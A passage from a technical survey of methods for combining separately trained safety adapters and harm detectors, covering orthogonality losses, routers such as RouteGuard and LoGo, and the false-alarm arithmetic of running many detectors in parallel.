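A loss penalizes an adapter's changes on other inputs but does not rule them out. *Z-Erase* sets a limit on how much unrelated images may change and strengthens erasure only while the change stays within that limit. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the restriction into the weights of an image generator. It finds the directions in which the embeddings of ordinary captions (lists of numbers that represent the captions) have almost no component. A matrix P keeps only those directions, and the safety edit ΔW becomes ΔW·P. If an ordinary caption's embedding c lies entirely in the directions P removes, then Pc = 0 and the edit has no effect on that caption in that layer.

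The drawback is that harmful captions use many of the same directions as ordinary ones. When Wei, Li and colleagues protected a large share of the directions in every layer, a nudity detector still found 178 exposed body parts in images from unsafe prompts, compared with 560 from the original model. Protecting fewer directions cut the count to 54, but FID worsened from 31.26 to 40.28.

Some concepts also remained entangled. When the researchers erased the tench, a freshwater fish, the model's success rate at drawing cassette players dropped by 11 percentage points, as did its rate for churches. An adapter can have a residual of exactly zero on the examples its designers protected and still disturb concepts they didn't think to protect.

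### Forcing adapters apart

Two adapters that affect the same input might still combine well if they change the activations in different directions. Researchers usually aim for orthogonal changes, whose inner product is zero.

*DyME* trains LoRA adapters for an image generator so that they combine cleanly. Each adapter erases one concept, such as an animal or a cartoon character. When a request involves several of these concepts, the system runs the relevant adapters separately and averages their predictions at each denoising step, which this report calls ensembling rather than merging.

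The training adds two losses to the one that teaches erasure. The first works on activations, in the layers where the image generator consults the caption. Let ΔOᵢ be the change that adapter i makes to such a layer's output. For each pair of adapters, the loss penalises

cos(ΔOᵢ, ΔOⱼ)

which is 1 if the two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. As written, the loss is lowest at −1, where the changes point in opposite directions and could cancel. The erasure loss presumably stops the adapters from going that far.

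This loss only separates the adapters on prompts that appear in training, so the second one works on the weights. In the relevant layers, two matrices act one after the other: the value matrix Wᵥ extracts content from the caption, and the output matrix Wₒ passes it on. Let Mᵢ be the change that adapter i makes to their product WₒWᵥ. The theorem in *DyME* says that the two adapters' changes are orthogonal for every caption if

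MᵢᵀMⱼ + MⱼᵀMᵢ = 0

The second loss is meant to shrink the size of the left-hand side. (The displayed equation has a minus sign in front, which would reward overlap and is presumably a misprint.)

The condition makes the two adapters' changes orthogonal for any input x that reaches both. The inner product of the changes is xᵀMᵢᵀMⱼx. This is a single number, so it equals its transpose, xᵀMⱼᵀMᵢx. It is therefore half of xᵀ(MᵢᵀMⱼ + MⱼᵀMᵢ)x, which the condition sets to zero.

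For example, suppose adapter i adds its two-number input, (a, b), and adapter j adds the same input rotated by a quarter turn, (−b, a). The inner product of the two changes is −ab + ab = 0 for any a and b. But this depends on both adapters receiving the same input. If adapter i receives (1, 0) and adapter j receives (0, −1), both add (1, 0), and the changes overlap completely.

The theorem is stated for any pair of image inputs, but its proof works only if the two adapters have the same attention pattern, meaning that each caption word gets the same weight in both. Because DyME runs the adapters separately, their image features can diverge in earlier layers. When they do, the condition is only an approximate safeguard. A stricter condition, MᵢᵀMⱼ = 0, would also work for different inputs.

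### What the two losses achieve

The main test uses everyday categories from CIFAR-100, an image dataset. A prompt such as "a photo of the beaver, dolphin, and otter" names several concepts that the system should erase, and an image fails if any of them appears. The table gives the percentage of images that fail.

| Concepts to erase | No adapters | Adapters without the losses | Adapters with both losses |
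|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.5 | 40.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 47.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 67.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 58.5 | 6.0 |

The effect is very large. The increase from two concepts to five looks worse than it is, because an image with five targets has more chances to fail. If each concept survived independently, failure rates of 2 per cent for two concepts and 6 per cent for five would both correspond to about 1 per cent per concept.

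*DyME* also has an ablation with two target concepts, which shows where the improvement comes from:

| Set-up | Failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither loss | 40.0 |
| Weight loss only | 34.5 |
| Orthogonal B matrices only | 19.0 |
| Activation loss only | 8.5 |
| Both losses | 2.0 |
| Both losses, but merging or switching adapters | 53.25 |

DyME's activation loss, which separates the adapters on real prompts, matters much more than its weight loss. A simpler weight condition from earlier work, which makes the adapters' B matrices orthogonal, did better than DyME's weight loss alone but worse than the activation loss.

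The last row averages the results of two alternatives to DyME's ensembling, which are merging the adapters by adding their weights and switching between adapters at different denoising steps. Even with both orthogonality losses, these alternatives failed more often on average than ensembling did with neither loss. This is a reason to be cautious about merging, but the table doesn't give separate figures for merging and switching, so one may be much worse than the other.

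DyME's results are weaker for broad requests. On a benchmark of cartoon characters grouped by series and brand, its designers tried erasing whole brands, with up to 62 characters each. Erased characters still appeared in 6.5 per cent of images for small brands, 24.5 per cent for medium ones and 51 per cent for large ones. With MACE, which fuses its adapters in advance, they appeared in only 4.5 per cent of images for large brands. But MACE drew the characters it was supposed to keep in only 2.5 per cent of test images, compared with 7.5 per cent for the original model, already a very poor result.

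Averaging may explain some of the decline, since it reduces each of 62 adapters to 1/62 of its strength. Orthogonality could make this worse, because orthogonal changes share no component that averaging would preserve.

*DyME*'s results on unrelated images match the original model's exactly because the system switches off all the adapters when a prompt names none of the erased concepts. The results therefore show the benefit of knowing which adapters a prompt needs, but they don't measure how much an adapter would disturb an unrelated image if it were on.

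The main obstacle for the three-team company is that both losses compare pairs of adapters during training, which trains each adapter to avoid the others. Separate teams train their adapters without this comparison, so their results will probably be closer to those in the column without the losses.

### Separation without joint training

Teams that work separately could still share something less than their full training data. One option is for them to train in sequence. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses a method called O-LoRA, in which each new adapter trains while all the earlier ones stay frozen and active. The loss for adapter k includes the penalty

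λ · Σ ‖AᵢAₖᵀ‖²

summed over every earlier adapter i. The penalty discourages the new adapter from responding to the same input features as an earlier one. The fraud team would need the violence team's finished A matrices but none of its prompts. However, the first team to train can't avoid anyone, and the last has to avoid everyone. The experiments with O-LoRA also taught a language model facts, not refusals.

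*Unraveling LoRA Interference* uses activations from the other tasks to choose a starting A₂ whose output on those activations is as close to zero as possible. If A₂ gives zero on the first task's activations, B₂A₂ does too, regardless of what B₂ learns. Keeping A₂ fixed during training significantly reduced accuracy on the second task, so the researchers let it change.

For more than two tasks, the method combines activations from all the other tasks, and the researchers suggest averaging each task's activations to keep this manageable. This could suit the company, because the self-harm team could send the other teams averages instead of disturbing messages. However, the averages would contain little information about rare or borderline requests, and *Palette*'s results suggest that borderline requests matter most.

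### Weakening redundant adapters at run time

Overlap is less of a problem if the system can measure it and compensate. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for adapters that erase concepts from image generators. These adapters resemble LoRAs, but they are small networks that add a correction to a layer's output instead of changing a weight matrix.

For each concept, the researchers run 500 prompts that mention it and find the directions in which the activations vary most, which they call the concept's sensitive directions. For the singer Ariana Grande, between 6 and 12 directions per layer were enough to account for 99 per cent of the variation, in layers with 640 or 1,280 dimensions. Training then penalises any change an adapter makes outside its concept's directions. At this stage, the researchers can train each adapter without using any information about the others.

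Let Vₘ be a matrix whose columns are the Kₘ sensitive directions of concept m, each of length 1 and at right angles to the rest. The overlap between concepts m and n is

Oₘₙ = ‖VₘᵀVₙ‖² / min(Kₘ, Kₙ)

The numerator is the sum of the squared inner products between each direction of one concept and each direction of the other. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are orthogonal and 1 if one set contains the other.

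Each adapter also has an activity level between 0 and 1, which depends on how strongly the current image shows its concept and on the stage of denoising. The system averages concept m's overlap with the other concepts, giving more weight to the active ones, and multiplies adapter m's output by

1 / (1 + average overlap)

Suppose a layer has four dimensions. The violence adapter uses the first and second, the self-harm adapter uses the first and third because both harms involve blood, and the fraud adapter uses the fourth. The violence and self-harm adapters share one of their two dimensions, so their overlap is 0.5, and neither overlaps with the fraud adapter. If only the violence and self-harm adapters are active, each has an average overlap of 0.5 and runs at 1/1.5, or 67 per cent, of its strength. If each would add 1 along the shared dimension at full strength, their combined change falls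 from 2 to 1.33.

The example also shows two weaknesses in the correction. It weakens the whole adapter, so the direction that only the violence adapter covers also drops to 67 per cent. And if the fraud adapter becomes fully active, the violence adapter's average overlap falls to 0.25, which raises its strength to 80 per cent. The combined change along the blood direction then rises to 1.6, even though fraud has nothing to do with blood.

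Averaging also means that the correction never goes below one half. This is right for two identical adapters, which together have the effect of one, but ten identical adapters would still have the effect of five.

In practice, the system as a whole scales well. Gong and colleagues erased up to three cartoon characters at once and measured how far images of Pikachu, a character they wanted to keep, moved from the original model's. The distance was 19.74 after erasing one character, 21.53 after two and 23.68 after three. For MACE, it was 91.78 after one and 120.84 after three. With celebrities, a classifier still recognised 1.46 per cent of the erased faces when GRACE removed 10 people and 3.29 per cent when it removed 50. Recognition of the people meant to be kept was 88.71 per cent after 10 removals and 83.02 per cent after 50, compared with 90.12 per cent in the original model.

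Gong and colleagues don't report what happens without the overlap correction, so it is unclear whether the correction contributes to these results. Their ablations erase only nudity, so there is no second concept for it to overlap with. The ablations do support restricting each adapter to its own concept. Removing the penalty on changes outside that concept left nudity erasure intact but worsened FID on ordinary images from 19.27 to 28.30.

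### Does orthogonality itself help?

In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested orthogonality more directly, with a method that guarantees it. Their method, Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout, randomly assigns each number in a layer's output to one adapter, and only that adapter may change it. With two adapters, each gets about half of the numbers, and the method doubles the changes it keeps to make up for those it drops.

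Suppose one adapter would add (2, 4, 6, 8) and another would add (1, 3, 5, 7). If the first keeps only the outer two positions, the second keeps only the inner two, and the kept values are doubled, the changes become (4, 0, 0, 16) and (0, 6, 10, 0). They never use the same position, so their inner product is always zero. This works on trained LoRAs and needs no further training.

The researchers trained 30 LoRAs that each teach an image generator one object, then combined every pair in three ways: normal addition, ordinary random dropout, and orthogonal dropout. Ordinary dropout is a useful control because it discards the same amount of each adapter but lets the remaining parts overlap. Each method produced 1,740 images, and five people judged which images showed both objects better.

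They preferred normal addition to orthogonal dropout in 81.3 per cent of cases. Between the two kinds of dropout, they chose the orthogonal one in 52.7 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. Normal addition also scored best on all five measures of image quality. Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality alone helps little when combining concepts, and that some of the interaction between adapters may even be useful.

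This seems to contradict *DyME*, where orthogonality reduced failures from 40 per cent to 2, but the two studies impose orthogonality differently. DyME's adapters learn to erase their concepts while staying orthogonal, so training can find new ways to erase them. Dropout hides random parts of finished adapters. Averaged over many random draws, its output is the same as normal addition's. In the example above, both give (3, 7, 11, 15). An adapter that tends to push the model the wrong way on another's inputs therefore still does so on average.

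The studies also had different amounts of interference to remove. Normal addition worked reasonably well for drawing two objects, whereas DyME's adapters often failed without the extra losses. The judges checked for two objects that should appear, while DyME's classifier checked for concepts that should not. An adapter that adds a dog to a picture can lose much of its output and still produce a recognisable dog. Zhang and colleagues found that their LoRAs kept their meaning even with 90 per cent of the output dropped.

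Orthogonal changes can also still interfere, because later layers respond to the combined change. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two activations is high enough. On a fraudulent request, the fraud adapter adds (2, 0) and the violence adapter adds (0, −2). These changes are orthogonal, but together they leave the sum unchanged, so they have no net effect on refusal. This wouldn't happen if the violence adapter did nothing on this request, which is the goal of *Palette*'s training.

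Results from language models also suggest that the angle between weight updates is a poor guide to how well adapters combine. *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation* (2025) adds adapters directly, relying on the tendency of independent updates in very large spaces to be nearly orthogonal. *PermDoRA* (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between adapters for different subject domains and found about 0.15 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.10 on Mistral-7B, well above what random updates of that size would have. But a more elaborate, geometry-based merge rule was no more useful on Mistral, despite the lower overlap. *SCALE-LoRA* (2026) reduces overlap when it combines adapters, but only as a heuristic, without assuming that orthogonal weights have independent meanings.

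*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), however, provides some evidence that making adapters more orthogonal can help. It adjusts the weights of finished LoRAs to bring them closer to orthogonal, without using any data. This significantly improved merging on several models and did little harm to the individual tasks. It may have helped because, unlike dropout, it changes the adapters' average effect. It would also be easy for a company to try on adapters from different suppliers.

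Forcing adapters apart might work less well for safety adapters than for adapters trained on unrelated tasks, because some of the overlap between safety adapters is valuable. The seven adapters in AlignGuard reduced harms in one another's categories, and the best merged version beat every single-harm adapter. If the fraud and violence adapters have both learned a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, separating them could remove the part that helps with a request neither adapter's developers expected. A company that separates its adapters should therefore compare their performance before and after on all its harm categories and on some harms outside them.

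## Choosing which adapters to run on each input

An inactive adapter can't interfere with anything, so a company could leave its adapters unchanged and run only the ones each input needs. It would then need a way to choose them, and an adapter that is wrongly left inactive can't correct the mistake because it never processes the input.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* provides the most detailed test of this approach on harm categories, using a routed system called RouteGuard. RouteGuard only detects harm, and its specialists are fine-tuned copies of a small guard model rather than LoRAs. Its routing would work the same way with adapters, but the system might not be as accurate.

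### How RouteGuard works

RouteGuard has five specialists, each responsible for one domain:

| Specialist | Harm categories |
|---|---|
| Agent | Agent safety |
| Cyber | Cyberattacks; copyright violations; sensitive information about organisations and governments |
| Harm | Physical harm, weapons and drugs; self-harm; mental health crises; animal abuse; child abuse |
| Non-violent | Non-violent unethical behaviour |
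| Social | Hate speech, discrimination and harassment; controversial topics and politics; misinformation; sexually explicit content |

Each specialist has 0.6 billion parameters and lists the categories in its own domain that a conversation violates, or outputs "none". The router is another fine-tuned guard model, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It runs first and outputs a set of domains, such as {cyber, social}, or the empty set {} if the conversation looks safe.

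Let R(x) be the set of domains that the router selects for conversation x, and let Eᵢ(x) be the categories that specialist i reports. The final answer is the union

V(x) = ⋃ Eᵢ(x), over all i in R(x)

If the router selects no specialist, or every selected specialist outputs "none", RouteGuard labels the conversation safe. In training, the correct set for the router contains every domain with at least one violated category.

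The table of specialists includes only 14 of GuardZoo's 15 categories, omitting terrorism and organised crime. This may just be an error in the paper's appendix. If the table is accurate, though, the training rule would teach the router to send a conversation that violates only this category to no specialist, and RouteGuard would label it safe. A simple check that every category has a specialist would catch this mistake, which is easy to make when dividing up a taxonomy.

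### One request, three routes

Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a mosque's website and replacing the home page with abuse of Muslims. The request violates two categories, cyberattacks and hate speech, which belong to different specialists. If both specialists work correctly, the result depends on the router:

| Router selects | Specialists report | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| {cyber, social} | Cyberattack; hate speech | Unsafe, both categories |
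| {cyber} | Cyberattack | Unsafe, cyberattack only |
| {} | Nothing, because none of them runs | Safe |

When the router misses the social domain, the system still blocks the request but doesn't record the hate speech. This matters if the company suspends accounts for hate speech, or if it uses the label to decide which adapter writes the reply. When the router selects nothing, the request gets through even though either specialist would have caught it. That is a routing failure rather than a coverage gap, so training another specialist wouldn't help.

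Selecting too many domains does less damage than selecting too few. If the router also calls the harm specialist, that specialist can still output "none", so the extra call only adds some computation and a small risk of a false alarm. Specialists can't correct the router when it leaves out a domain, so it makes sense to train the router to include doubtful ones.

### Why the router limits recall

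Recall on a category is the share of the inputs violating it that the system labels with that category. Each category belongs to one specialist, so the system can report it only if the router selects that specialist and the specialist then finds the violation. Among inputs that violate a category,

system recall = (share sent to its specialist) × (specialist's recall on that share)

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the system's recall can't exceed the share of harmful conversations that the router sends to the right specialist. If the router sends 90 of 100 hateful conversations to the social specialist, and the specialist labels 80 of those 90 correctly, recall is 80 per cent. A perfect specialist would raise recall to 90 per cent, and raising it further would require a better router.

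The limit on blocking is looser, because any selected specialist can block a request. The mosque request gets through only if both routes fail. But a router that misses each domain 10 per cent of the time may miss both more than 1 per cent of the time, because if it misjudges the request as safe, it selects neither specialist.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* doesn't report how often its router misses each domain, but it tests the same five specialists with four simpler routers, such as one that copies the domains of the most similar training conversations. With those routers, micro F1 was between 55.41 and 66.74, compared with 70.58 to 72.21 for RouteGuard's own routers. Changing only the router can therefore lower micro F1 by almost 17 points.

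RouteGuard's smallest router, at 0.6B parameters, seems to miss some harmful inputs or raise extra false alarms. The routed system's unsafe F1 was 88.67, slightly below the 89.81 of a single 0.6B model covering all categories. The routed system was still better at identifying the types of violation, with a macro F1 of 67.76 compared with 62.65.

### A tie on familiar data and a lead on new data

RouteGuard's advantage over all-category detectors depends heavily on where the test conversations come from. The graph router in the last row uses the same specialists as RouteGuard and was the best of the simpler routers on both kinds of source by micro F1:

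| System | Micro F1, familiar sources | Micro F1, new sources | Unsafe F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 72.21 | 53.00 | 66.33 |
| RouteGuard, 4B router | 71.88 | 53.08 | 66.05 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), all categories | 71.84 | 23.08 | 36.94 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), all categories | 70.35 | 46.38 | 66.11 |
| Graph router | 66.74 | 38.78 | 54.09 |

RouteGuard leads the best all-category model by 0.37 points on familiar sources. The test set has only about 5,000 conversations, so this lead could easily be chance. RouteGuard also has more parameters, because it adds five specialists to an 8B router.

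RouteGuard's lead on new sources is much larger, at almost 7 points over Llama Guard 3 and 30 over Qwen3Guard (8B), the model the larger router was built from. RouteGuard and Llama Guard 3 have nearly the same unsafe F1 there, so RouteGuard's advantage over it is in identifying the type of harm, not in detecting that content is unsafe. Perhaps choosing between five broad domains transfers to new data better than choosing between 15 categories. Specialisation alone isn't enough, because the graph router, with the same specialists, did worse than Llama Guard 3. The new sources are only two datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, so a third might change the ranking.

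### Is task interference the reason?

The paper attributes the weakness of all-category detectors to task interference, meaning that a single model has to learn decision boundaries that conflict. To check this, its researchers compared specialists with all-category models of the same size, one domain at a time. The table gives the specialist's lead in macro F1, in points:

| Domain | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
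|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | +13.7 | +13.3 | +10.5 |
| Harm | +5.5 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| Cyber | +3.1 | +1.9 | +2.3 |
| Social | +1.7 | −2.8 | −2.4 |
| Non-violent | −1.1 | −1.1 | +0.5 |

The agent safety results fit the claim well. At the smallest size, the specialist scored 94.37 and the all-category model scored 80.64. A model that has mostly learned to detect offensive or dangerous content might well do poorly on actions that are unsafe only because the user didn't authorise them.

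The claim has much less support in the other domains. The all-category model wins 4 of the 15 comparisons. Excluding agent safety, the specialists' average lead is 2.3 points at 0.6B, 0.1 at 4B and 0.6 at 8B. The lead seems to come more from the small model's limited capacity than from the categories being hard to learn together. In the social domain, training on all the categories may even have helped the larger models.

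These scores also seem to come from an easier test than the overall results. The 8B all-category model's scores on the listed categories average to a macro F1 of about 78, but its overall score was 70.54. Each domain's test may leave out conversations from other domains, in which case a specialist's false alarms on those conversations wouldn't lower its score.

Another experiment replaced the specialists with five overlapping experts. Each was a 0.6B model trained on all the categories, and they differed only in their random seeds. For each training conversation, the researchers tried every group of a given size and trained a router to select the one whose combined answer was most accurate. This is a useful control because the pool has as many parameters as RouteGuard's.

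With a 0.6B router, selecting two overlapping experts gave a slightly higher macro F1 than RouteGuard. With a 4B router, RouteGuard did better, reaching 70.24, while the overlapping experts barely improved. Models that differ only in their random seeds probably make similar mistakes, so a better router gains little by choosing between them. It can gain more by choosing between specialists, but only if it is accurate enough to choose well.

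The three-team company already trains its adapters separately, so its problems start only when it combines them. RouteGuard's results therefore suggest that an agent-safety detector should probably be separate, but they provide little evidence about whether fraud and violence adapters would interfere with each other.

### Adding a category later

To add a stalking detector with RouteGuard's design, the company would train a new specialist, leave the old ones frozen and update the router. The paper simulates this by introducing the five domains one at a time, in the order agent, harm, social, cyber and non-violent. After each addition, it updates the router on a 20 per cent sample of the data from every domain introduced so far.

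The comparison models were single detectors fine-tuned on each new domain in turn. They became worse at naming violations as domains were added, while RouteGuard retained more of its performance. But RouteGuard's router had a 20 per cent sample of the data from earlier domains, and the single detectors apparently didn't. Giving them the same sample would be a fairer test. According to the paper, RouteGuard depends on keeping some old data.

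This restricts teams that work separately. The stalking team can build its specialist alone, but whoever maintains the router needs examples from the violence, self-harm and fraud teams. The frozen specialists may also need updating, because they learned to answer "none" only on the categories that existed when they were trained. The violence specialist, for example, has never learned whether to ignore a request about tracking an ex-partner's car. If it flags the request as violence, the union will include that label whenever the router selects that specialist.

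Campbell and colleagues use a router to choose between six harm-correcting LoRAs, and they similarly expect a new adapter to require only minor retraining of the router. The router achieved an F1 above 80 per cent across the six categories. But its training and test labels came from the guard model Granite Guardian, so the score partly measures how well the router imitates that model.

### Routing between LoRA detectors

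*MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the company's setup because it trains a separate LoRA detector for each of five kinds of rule violation on Reddit. The categories include incivility, bad-faith argument, and a mixture of spam and misinformation, so only some resemble harm categories in a safety policy. A small classifier gives each detector a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In one version, the system removes a comment if the detectors that flag it for removal have a combined weight above 0.5.

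This rule can overrule a correct specialist. Suppose the incivility detector has a weight of 0.40, the spam detector 0.35 and the others 0.25 between them. If only the incivility detector flags a comment, the total is 0.40 and the comment stays up. RouteGuard's union would remove it. Goyal and colleagues suspect this is why using more violation detectors didn't improve their results, since breaking a single rule should be enough for removal.

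The classifier identified the right type of violation only 62 per cent of the time, and in 69.3 per cent of decisions one detector had more than half the weight and so determined the result. The system's best version still had a micro F1 of 0.67 on 30 communities absent from the training data, compared with 0.656 for the best single model trained on pooled data. The detectors probably catch some violations of types assigned to other detectors, so sending a comment to the wrong one often does no harm. RouteGuard's specialists are trained to ignore other domains, so they can't compensate for routing errors in this way.

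Liang and Liao (2026), in *LS-Guard*, avoid the need for a learned router, but their LoRAs don't correspond to harm categories. One central LoRA learns about safety in general, and each of the others learns the weaknesses of one chat model, such as GPT-3.5 or Mistral. The system knows which chat model it is protecting, so it always selects the right LoRA. With W as the frozen weight matrix, each adapted layer computes

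Wx + γ · (central LoRA's output) + (1 − γ) · (specific LoRA's output)

The detector worked best with γ at about 0.7. Removing either kind of LoRA lowered F1 by 1.6 to 3.4 points, depending on the chat model. A company could use this structure by giving its teams a common safety adapter and asking each team to train a smaller correction for the harm it handles. The common adapter would then give some protection even when a router chose the wrong correction.

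The three-team company couldn't copy the training as easily. Liang and Liao trained all the LoRAs together, with the penalty

Σ ‖(BᵢAᵢ)ᵀ(BⱼAⱼ)‖², over every pair of adapters i and j

When this is zero, every pair meets the stricter version of *DyME*'s orthogonality condition. A moderate penalty improved detection, but a strong one made it worse, perhaps because it prevented the adapters from sharing useful features. LoRAs trained without the penalty on data from different chat models had very similar weights.

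### Weighting adapters by how strongly they respond

Training a router requires examples from every category. Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, propose a method called LoGo that needs no such training. It selects and weights LoRAs for each input according to how strongly they respond to it:

1. Run the input through the model once with every adapter attached.
2. In the last block of the model, measure the size of each adapter's output, sᵢ = ‖ΔWᵢh‖, where h is the activation for the input's last token.
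3. Keep the k adapters with the largest scores.
4. Give each of them the weight sᵢ divided by the sum of the selected scores, and generate the answer with their weighted outputs.

If the fraud, violence and self-harm adapters score 4, 3 and 1, their weights are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Another version of LoGo scores adapters by how concentrated their output is rather than how large it is.

The score sᵢ also appears in the residual bound for merged adapters, where it counts as a disturbance when the input lies outside the adapter's category. LoGo uses it as a sign of relevance. Both interpretations can be right if each adapter responds strongly inside its category and weakly elsewhere, which *Palette*'s training encourages. But an adapter with large off-target residuals would receive a high weight on inputs where it does damage.

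The mathematical justification has the same limitation. If an adapter changes the activation by Δz, the model's loss changes by approximately g · Δz, where g is the gradient of the loss. The size of this change can't exceed ‖g‖ × ‖Δz‖, so a bigger response allows a bigger effect but doesn't determine whether that effect is good or bad.

Lee and colleagues tested LoGo with 260 LoRAs for ordinary language tasks, not safety. They argue that interference should be minor because low-rank updates can disturb the model only in a few directions, unrelated adapters receive little weight on any given input, and the adapters are never permanently merged. They also compared the outputs of the 20 adapters selected for each input and found that only about 16 per cent of pairs pointed in opposing directions.

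That last figure still means that about 30 of the 190 pairs formed by twenty adapters oppose each other on a typical input. Adapters that agree can also interfere, as with matching signs in a merge. A more direct test is to compare LoGo's combination with the highest-scoring adapter alone. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the single adapter scored 43.3 and the combination 38.3. The combination did better at turning structured data into text, scoring 50.2 compared with 40.7. The percentage of opposing pairs doesn't show whether combining adapters will help or hurt on a given task.

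Choosing the wrong adapter matters when adapters change the model's answers. In a separate test, the base model solved 3.8 per cent of school maths problems. A maths LoRA raised this to 14.6 per cent, but a medical LoRA lowered it to 2.4 per cent and a creative-writing LoRA to 1.4 per cent. An adapter that changes answers always affects the text, even when it is chosen by mistake, while a detector can output "none".

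RouteGuard can also select no adapters, whereas LoGo always selects k and makes their weights add up to 1. With a pool of safety adapters, even a question about cooking would activate some of them, which could increase over-refusal. The gate in *CLEAR* can instead reduce its adapter's strength on low-risk prompts. It assesses the prompt with the adapter switched off, so the adapter can't affect the decision about its own strength. A company could use a gate to decide how much safety intervention a prompt needs and LoGo's scores to divide that intervention between adapters.

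The extra pass takes little time for a small pool. At about 0.005 seconds per adapter, it would take the three-team company 0.015 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for all 260 LoRAs.

### Choosing again for every token

A routed system can also change which adapters it uses as it writes. *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeMoE, a system in which a small router in each layer selects two LoRAs for every token, or word fragment. Much as in the three-team company, the LoRAs were trained separately, one per harm category, and stayed frozen while the routers were trained. But these LoRAs were trained on unsafe answers, so they aren't safety adapters. The routers learned from 800 safe, informative answers how to combine the LoRAs to produce safe answers.

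With four LoRAs, a GPT-4o judge rated 86.5 per cent of the answers to harmful prompts as safe, compared with 17.4 per cent for the base model, Mistral-7B. This rose to 90.1 per cent with ten LoRAs and 90.8 per cent with 18. The 800 training answers covered only four harm categories, yet safety improved in all the others too. So adding separately trained adapters didn't damage the system as a whole, although the tests don't compare how each adapter performs alone and alongside the others.

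When the researchers selected a single LoRA based on the last token of the prompt and kept it for the whole response, the model produced unsafe text. This is unsurprising, because each of these LoRAs is unsafe on its own. When they instead chose a LoRA for each token and used it in every layer, the model gave safe answers 84 per cent of the time. A fixed choice should work much better for real safety adapters, as in the system from Campbell and colleagues, where one adapter rewrites the whole response.

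A router is also limited by what its adapters can do. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues replaced the LoRAs with four that had learned only to refuse, the system refused almost everything, even though the routers were trained on the same 800 informative answers. If the company's three adapters all give curt refusals, no router can combine them into a sympathetic reply with a helpline number. A more serious weakness of SafeMoE, which its designers acknowledge, is that the harmful knowledge remains in the LoRAs, so anyone who can change the weights or bypass the routers can recover it.

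Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, give the clearest before-and-after figures for a safety expert in a routed system. They trained experts for maths, code, tool use and safety separately, added an expert that preserves the original model, and trained a router on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data. The experts are large blocks of the network rather than LoRAs. The safety expert scored 94.6 on safety tests when paired only with the original model and 94.0 in the full system, an interference loss of 0.6 points. Averaging separately trained models, without the same extensive training on maths and code, gave 78.5.

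The system gets this result by running all five experts on every token, with the router setting their weights. When Morrison and colleagues allowed only one expert per token, safety fell to 86.5, and with two it was 91.9. Running fewer experts saves computation, but here it reduced safety more than interference between the experts did. The system has only one safety expert, so the 0.6-point difference measures how maths, code and tool use affect safety, not how one harm category affects another.

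## Running every adapter and combining the verdicts

A company can avoid both merging and routing by running every adapter separately on each input and combining only the results. This works best for detectors. The weights stay separate, so the fraud detector gives the same score whether it runs alone or beside fourteen others. If the system blocks any input that at least one detector flags, adding a detector can only increase what gets blocked, and interference can't rise above zero. But each detector adds false alarms.

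The classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) applies this "any" rule within a single model. It scores each of seven harm categories independently from 0 to 1 and labels the input safe only if every score is below its threshold, normally 0.5.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose each of N detectors wrongly flags a share p of harmless inputs, and their mistakes are independent. A harmless input gets through only if it passes all N, so the system wrongly flags a share

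1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs, three detectors together flag 3 per cent. Fifteen detectors, one for each GuardZoo category, flag 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14 per cent. A service that receives a million harmless messages a day would block 140,000 of them with fifteen detectors and 10,000 with one.

To hold the total false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, each of the fifteen detectors must have a rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/15), or about 0.067 per cent. This is the Šidák correction, which *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes for alarms that run in parallel. It assumes that the detectors' false alarms are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the total rate by the number of detectors, which gives almost the same figure here and works however the false alarms are related.

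Stricter thresholds reintroduce interference. Suppose the fraud detector blocks 90 of 100 fraudulent requests at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent but only 80 at 0.067 per cent. Tightening its threshold to accommodate the other fourteen detectors then lowers its detection rate by 10 percentage points, even though its weights haven't changed.

Such low rates are also hard to measure. At 0.067 per cent, 10,000 harmless test inputs would produce about seven false alarms, and chance could easily make that four or ten. It is more practical to run all fifteen detectors on the same harmless inputs and tighten their thresholds until together they flag 1 per cent of them. The company could tighten some less than others, allowing more false alarms for child abuse than for profanity.

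### When detectors make the same mistakes

Real detectors' mistakes are rarely independent. If all fifteen wrongly flag the same inputs, the combined false-positive rate stays at 1 per cent, and if they never flag the same one, it reaches 15 per cent. Independence is therefore close to the worst case. Suppose every detector wrongly flags the same 0.5 per cent of harmless inputs, and each also makes independent mistakes on another 0.5 per cent. The combined rate is then about 7.7 per cent.

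Overlap has the opposite effect on misses. If the harassment and privacy detectors each miss 20 per cent of blackmail messages, together they miss 4 per cent when their misses are independent, but 20 per cent when they miss the same messages.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured both kinds of overlap with seven general safety monitors, each set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts. Of 344 harmful requests that the protected model would answer under some wording, the best monitor missed 153. The best pair missed 108, but its false-alarm rate was 1.8 per cent. When Karne loosened the best single monitor to the same rate, it missed 116, so only eight of the pair's 45 extra catches came from adding the second monitor.

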